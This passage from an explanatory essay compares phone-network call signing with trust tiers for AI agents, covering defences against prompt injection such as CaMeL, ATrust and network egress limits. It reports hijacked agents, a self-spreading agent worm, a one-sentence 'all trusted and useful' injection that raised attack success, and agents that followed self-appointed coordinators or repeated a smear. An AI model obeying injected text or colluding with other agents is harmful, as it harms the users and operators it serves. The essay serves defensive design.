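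A separate rule requires phone companies to refuse some traffic. Each company has to file its plan for preventing illegal calls with a federal database. Other companies may accept its calls only if it has filed and the FCC hasn't removed it from the database. The database listed 10,872 companies in April 2026. A listing is weak evidence of good conduct, and the FCC is looking into whether some entities create dummy filings that fraudsters can use to start calling quickly.

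Many calls still arrive without a grade. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from the software vendor's customers, reports that 54.8% of calls were signed, the highest share the company has recorded. The share was 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). The standards work only on internet-based phone networks, and smaller companies have been slower to replace their older equipment. TNS (2026), another vendor, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones.

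The grades do contain some information. In TransNexus's August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A, 3.8% of those graded B and 7.8% of those graded C. But the ten signers with the largest share of robocalls still gave an A to 71% of their calls.

Some of those grades are wrong even about the number. A bankers' association cited by the FCC examined 12,900 calls in which fraudsters had spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice. Lingo had accepted its customer's word that the customer could use the numbers.

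It is hard to tell how much STIR/SHAKEN has reduced unwanted calls. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports that robocalls that month were down nearly 24% from a year earlier, although the total for the first ten months of 2025 rose slightly. The monthly count was already falling in September 2025, when TransNexus recorded its lowest share of signed calls in 18 months, so something other than call signing probably contributed to the drop. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* still puts illegal robocalls at billions a month.

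Phone companies could apparently stop many illegal calls by refusing traffic from a few carriers. In one analysis the FCC cites, 25 carriers, equal to about 0.2% of the number of companies in the database, accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined. The FCC believes some companies don't look closely at their partners because they want the revenue. The body that governs the signing credentials hasn't made up for this lack of scrutiny. It told the FCC that it had permanently revoked credentials on its own initiative only when companies failed to pay fees or supply revenue data.

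A booking company shouldn't put every agent with a signed card in its top tier, because that would repeat the mistake of treating an A as proof of honesty. The company also shouldn't let agents, or companies they pay, assign the tiers without outside checks.

### Tier schemes for agents

In *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends sorting a company's agents into three network zones: public, internal operational and privileged. To reach an agent in another zone, a caller needs a permitted network route and an identity on that agent's list of authorised callers. Further rules can block the caller from using particular tools even after it connects.

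The booking company could put the agent that talks to hotels in the public zone, the one that changes reservations in the operational zone, and the one that makes payments in the privileged zone. If a hotel's message hijacked the public agent, that agent couldn't give orders directly to the payment agent. AWS also warns against trusting every internal agent by default, and OpenAI's July incident supports this.

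However, this scheme responds slowly to bad behaviour. Its alarms go off when somebody changes the network settings in a way that opens a forbidden route, but a hijacked agent can misuse its existing permissions without changing any settings. An administrator then has to notice the misuse and remove those permissions. AWS gives no test results for the scheme.

Another approach is to limit where information can flow, whoever sends it. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Each agent can contact only the outside addresses its job requires, and the network blocks and logs everything else. A separate program holds the agent's passwords and access keys and adds them to approved requests, so the agent never sees them. This design restricts outgoing traffic. The equivalent for incoming messages would be to accept only fixed fields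 from a hotel.

These limits still hold when an agent is wrong about who is speaking. Maiti cites experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which an outsider took over an agent by changing a display name. With Maiti's outgoing limits, a fooled travel agent couldn't send Maria's details to an attacker's server, though it could still send them to an approved hotel that an attacker had hijacked. During a 90-day deployment, an auditing agent found four severe problems, all involving exposed credentials. These findings are useful evidence about careless settings, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

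*Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safeguards that detect a harmful action from designs that make it impossible. A filter that searches outgoing messages for Maria's card number may miss a disguised copy, but an agent that never receives the number can't reveal it. Yao and colleagues propose applying this principle to whole networks of agents, but they haven't tested the proposal. Networks are harder to protect this way because agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

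The limits can also apply inside a single agent. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, derives its rules mainly from the user's request, so text that the agent reads later can't loosen them. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside content often contains instructions that the agent needs to follow. With GPT-4o, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark, the agent completed 33% of tasks under attack with CaMeL, compared with 61% without any defence.

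Zhang and Lu's own system, ATrust, instead expands what the agent trusts as a task proceeds:

1. The trusted set begins with only the user's request. In symbols, *E*₀ = *q*.
2. When a tool returns some text, a small language model splits it into separate pieces of information and labels each piece as related or unrelated to the task. It judges them against everything in the trusted set so far.
3. ATrust condenses the related pieces and adds them to the set, so that *E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ plus the new pieces.
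4. The agent uses the larger set to choose its next action, and the process repeats.

Suppose Maria's agent has to log in to a booking site, and the site emails a verification code. The code wasn't in Maria's request, so CaMeL might block its use. ATrust can admit the code because the agent needs it to log in, while excluding an instruction in the same inbox to forward all her emails.

On AgentDyn, ATrust cut the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 37.8% to 4.4%, and raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 56% to 61%. The growing trusted set helped block attacks. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time with the full system and 14.0% of the time when ATrust judged everything against the original request alone. Training also mattered, since the attack success rate rose to 35.1% when Zhang and Lu replaced their small trained model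 with a much larger general one.

The table compares the schemes. The CaMeL and ATrust results are for GPT-4o on AgentDyn.

| Scheme | Evidence used | What it permits | How trust ends | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN | What a phone company knows about its customer | A better grade, which can affect blocking and labels | Credentials expire or someone revokes them | 1.6% robocalls at grade A, 7.8% at C |
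| AWS zones | Identity and network location | Contact with listed agents and tools | An administrator changes the rules | None |
| Maiti's limits | The agent's job | Approved destinations, no direct access to keys | The operator removes a destination | Four credential problems found in 90 days |
| CaMeL | The user's request | Actions that fit rules drawn from the request | Outside text never gains trust | 0% of attacks and 0% of tasks succeeded |
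| ATrust | Relevance to the task so far | Text that can guide later actions | The task ends | 4.4% of attacks and 61% of tasks succeeded |

ATrust's weakness is that relevant text can be false, such as a claim that Maria has approved a deposit. Attackers can also target the labels directly. Zhang and Lu put a sentence before each injection asserting that the sources were "all trusted and useful", which raised the success rate against the GPT-4o-mini agent from 3.6% to 12.1%. An automated attack raised the rate to 8.3%. The update rule only adds to the trusted set, so a false claim that gets in can influence every later step of the task.

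The tests also used content that agents read through tools, such as web pages and emails, and assumed that service providers were honest. A hostile peer agent could adapt its story to the conversation and would probably be harder to resist. ATrust is best suited to selecting which parts of a hotel's message the travel agent may use, after the company has decided what the hotel can affect.

### Choosing a tier by the risk of compromise

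To choose among full access, limited access and refusal, an operator can compare what each is worth on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that full access to a hotel's agent brings $2 of benefit if the connection is honest and a $500 loss if it leads to a compromise. Limited access brings $1.50 or a $10 loss, because the hotel can quote a room but can't trigger a payment. Refusal brings nothing and costs nothing. If *p* is the chance of a compromise, the average values are:

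- Full access: 2(1 − *p*) − 500*p* = 2 − 502*p*
- Limited access: 1.50(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 1.50 − 11.50*p*
- Refusal: 0

Full access is the best choice when 2 − 502*p* is greater than 1.50 − 11.50*p*, which means *p* is below 0.50 / 490.50, or about 0.1%. Above that, limited access is best until *p* reaches 1.50 / 11.50, or about 13%, and refusal is best at higher values.

| Chance of compromise | Full access | Limited access | Best choice |
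|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $1.75 | $1.49 | Full |
| 1% | −$3.02 | $1.39 | Limited |
| 20% | −$98.40 | −$0.80 | Refusal |

Without a limited tier, the operator would have to refuse any agent with a risk above 2 / 502, or 0.4%. The limited tier lets the operator deal with agents more than 30 times as risky, at a cost of 50 cents per honest connection.

Full access is much harder to justify because the extra 50 cents has to make up for an extra $490 at risk. If every sender used the one-sentence attack once, ATrust's 12.1% failure rate would make limited access barely worthwhile. If only 1% of senders did, *p* would be about 0.12%, still slightly too high for full access.

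A clean record can't easily establish such a low risk either. If each connection has the same independent chance *p* of a compromise, the chance of *n* clean connections in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 13%, the operator needs about 22 clean connections. To be as confident that it is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000. A hotel with ten bookings a month would take 25 years to reach that number. A patient attacker can also behave well at first, which makes even that record less reliable.

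Most outside agents should therefore stay in the limited tier, including ones the operator has known for years. An operator that wants to give more access can justify it better by reducing the possible loss, for example by making payments refundable, than by waiting for a perfect record. The thresholds depend on the benefits and losses involved, but full access will be rare whenever it adds little benefit and a large possible loss.

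### Harm to people outside the connection

These thresholds leave out people who never agreed to the connection. Let *X* be the average harm to outsiders from a compromise under full access, and *Y* the harm under limited access. Adding them to the losses gives new thresholds:

- Full access is better than limited access if *p* < 0.50 / (490.50 + *X* − *Y*).
- Limited access is better than refusal if *p* < 1.50 / (11.50 + *Y*).

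| Harm to outsiders (full / limited) | Full access below | Limited access up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 13% |
| $500 / $20 | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| $500 / $500 | 0.10% | 0.3% |

In the middle row, where the limits also protect outsiders fairly well, both thresholds fall by half or more. In the bottom row, the limits protect only the operator, like AgentWorm's command restrictions, which blocked the harmful payload but did little to stop the spread. Limited access then has almost no advantage for outsiders, so the operator should refuse nearly every agent it wouldn't trust with full access.

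Self-propagating attacks can make *Y* much larger than the first victim's loss. Suppose each compromised agent compromises *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, the expected total number of later victims is *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …, which equals *R* / (1 − *R*). If each victim loses $10 and *R* is 0.5, *Y* is $10 and the limit for accepting a connection falls from 13% to 7%. If *R* is 0.9, *Y* is $90 and the limit falls to 1.5%. If *R* is 1 or more, the outbreak can keep growing until the attack runs short of new victims or someone intervenes.

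An operator that ignores harm to outsiders will accept too many connections. At an 8% risk of compromise, giving another agent limited access earns the booking company 58 cents on average. If a compromise also costs other people $20, the same connection loses $1.02 on average overall. Making the company pay for that harm would give it a reason to refuse the connection or control what its agent sends onward.

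Liability works only if a victim can trace the attack back to the company. Jennifer Tang of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, says in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that errors get harder to trace as information passes between agents. A rule requiring operators to restrict outgoing messages would avoid some of that difficulty, because an inspector could check for the restriction before anyone suffered a loss.

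### Newcomers and false identities

A newcomer's lack of a record isn't a good reason to refuse it. In an earlier example, about 6% of unknown hotel agents were dangerous. At that risk, full access would lose $28 per connection, while limited access would gain 81 cents. The small Lisbon hotel could start in the limited tier immediately, without finding a larger company to vouch for it.

An attacker can get around a per-agent loss limit by registering many new agents. If 100 agents each caused a $10 loss, the booking company could lose $1,000 even though no agent exceeded its limit. The company could cap its total losses from all new agents at, say, $50 a day. But the attacker could then use up that allowance every morning and shut out honest newcomers, so the company also needs a way to tell real businesses from invented ones.

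The FCC faces the same problem with shell companies, which let a banned phone company return under a new name. It has proposed that phone companies check whether a new partner has a real business address, speak with at least one of its owners or leaders, and compare its details with those of earlier partners. A hotel can pass such checks fairly easily because it has a building, but a start-up that runs an agent from somebody's flat may struggle. Owners also may not want to give copies of their identity documents to every partner.

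Checking the businesses behind the agents is more practical than checking each agent. The FCC makes a similar argument in proposing stricter checks on phone companies than on their customers, since the United States has about 11,000 listed phone companies but 471 million telephone connections. A business can also create new agents faster than anyone could vet them. All of a business's agents should share its loss limit, but the operator should still be able to suspend a single hijacked agent without cutting off the rest.

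The FCC also wants phone companies to ask whether anyone else has refused a new partner. This could expose a fraudster who moves from one company to another, but it could also lead every company to refuse a partner because of one company's mistake. The smear campaign on Microsoft's network showed how quickly agents can repeat a false accusation. An operator that learns of an earlier refusal should look at the evidence for it, so whoever refuses a connection has to keep that evidence.

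### Notice, appeal and expiry

Under the FCC's May 2026 proposal, a phone company that cuts off a partner would have to document its reasons and send them to the partner five business days beforehand. It would also have to notify companies it refused to connect with in the first place. Notice helps an honest business fix the problem. A hotel, for example, may not know that someone has hijacked its agent.

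Five days' warning would be too long during an outbreak. At one cycle a day, the worm in the AgentWorm model could infect about a thousand agents before the disconnection took effect. The booking company should therefore suspend the hotel's agent first and send its reasons immediately afterwards. The FCC is considering a similar approach for signing credentials, with immediate suspension for egregious conduct and a fuller review later.

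A useful notice would include the suspicious message, the restriction and how the hotel can regain access. The company shouldn't have to explain exactly how its filter detected the attack, because a hostile recipient could use that information to write an attack that evades it.

The hotel also needs somewhere to appeal if the company is wrong. Phone companies can appeal to the FCC when they lose their signing credentials. None has done so, but the governing body has rarely revoked credentials for bad conduct, so the lack of appeals is little evidence of whether the process is fair. The FCC expects phone companies to resolve disputes with each other themselves, though it has asked whether they need a formal process.

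Private negotiation may be enough when the hotel can easily find another booking company. If one platform controls most bookings, the hotel has little bargaining power, and an independent reviewer should be able to see the evidence and restore access. The reviewer could apply a test like Article 7's and require the platform to show that its restriction is strictly necessary and proportionate.

Trust should also expire. STIR/SHAKEN certificates run out after a set time, and the FCC requires phone companies to confirm their database filings by 1 March each year. Existing members also have to meet new standards. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet phone companies that already have direct access to US numbers must make the same extra certifications as new applicants.

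Yearly renewal is probably too slow for agents with full access. Suppose that after an agent passes a thorough check, there is a 0.01% chance each day that someone hijacks it unnoticed. After ten days, the chance that it has been hijacked reaches 0.1%, the limit for full access in the worked example. After a year it is 3.6%, which is still low enough for limited access. The operator should therefore check agents with more access more often, and recheck any agent that gets a new model, new tools or a new owner.

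IST goes further and recommends that operators be able to revoke an agent's access at any time in response to its behaviour. Tang cautions that this requires a record of normal behaviour and a way to find out what the agent has already accessed or changed. Large companies may have both, but small ones often don't. For a small hotel, fixed limits and automatic expiry are more realistic than constant monitoring.

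### Who should set the tier?

The AI model is the only party that reads every message, and its developer can train it to treat other agents with care. Under Anthropic's constitution, whether a party counts as a principal depends on its role, not on whether it is a person or an AI. If the booking company has a coordinating agent that assigns work to a Claude-based travel agent, the coordinator can be a principal. The hotel's agent is a peer, so the travel agent treats its instructions as information.

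Under the constitution, Claude should also check second-hand approvals before doing anything consequential. If the hotel's agent writes that Maria has agreed to a deposit, Claude should treat this as a report of an approval, not the approval itself. Passing the claim through more agents doesn't give it more authority. Claude also shouldn't go along with a group of agents that is drifting towards harm, even if they are its own copies. The OpenAI agents that followed self-appointed coordinators didn't show this independence.

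OpenAI's Model Spec reaches a similar result by giving outside text only the authority that somebody delegates to it. For instance, Maria could tell her agent to follow the hotel's check-in instructions without letting the hotel decide what to do with her card. This works only if software labels the text correctly, and mistakes are easy because A2A labels incoming requests "user".

These rules are sensible, but most apply only after the model has read a message. Models also don't always follow their developers' written rules. The model should be free to decline a suspicious request, end the conversation and alert a person. It shouldn't be able to promote a sender to a higher tier, because an attacker would then only have to persuade the model.

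Maria knows best what a cheap room is worth to her and how much she is willing to lose. She should be able to refuse any agent without giving a reason and to lower the spending limit. But she can't see how often other people have had trouble with the hotel's agent, and she will probably stop reading the warnings if her agent asks about every message. She can also accept risk only for herself, so she shouldn't be able to raise the limits above the booking company's.

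The booking company is best placed to set the tier because it can see the agent's traffic, enforce limits in ordinary software and repair any damage. But an operator may keep a bad partner for the revenue, as the telephone companies did, and a company that competes with its partners may refuse good ones. The FCC's proposal addresses both problems by requiring a phone company's decision to be objectively reasonable. A company that meets this standard would be protected from liability under federal telephone law and FCC rules for refusing a partner.

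That standard would suit booking companies too, with stricter scrutiny for dominant ones. A small operator could hire a specialist to vet its partners, as the FCC would allow small phone companies to do, but the operator would remain responsible for the result. If most operators relied on the same specialist, its mistakes would shut a hotel out almost everywhere, so the hotel would need a way to appeal to the specialist as well.

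A platform that serves many operators can notice an attack that looks like a single odd message to each of them, so it should be able to suspend an agent for everyone in an emergency. It shouldn't normally assign everyday trust tiers, because it knows less about what each operator's agent can do, and its errors affect more people. It also needs evidence about the particular agent it is judging. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US phone numbers, partly to prevent espionage. A company's nationality may matter for that purpose, but it is weak evidence of whether someone has hijacked a hotel's booking agent.

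Giving all four parties a veto means more honest agents are refused. If each party wrongly refuses 5% of honest agents, and their mistakes are independent, together they turn away 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The operator can reduce this by having the model and the platform refer doubtful cases to the operator instead of blocking them, and by moving a doubtful agent to a lower tier before refusing it. Any party that detects a clear attack is still justified in blocking it immediately.
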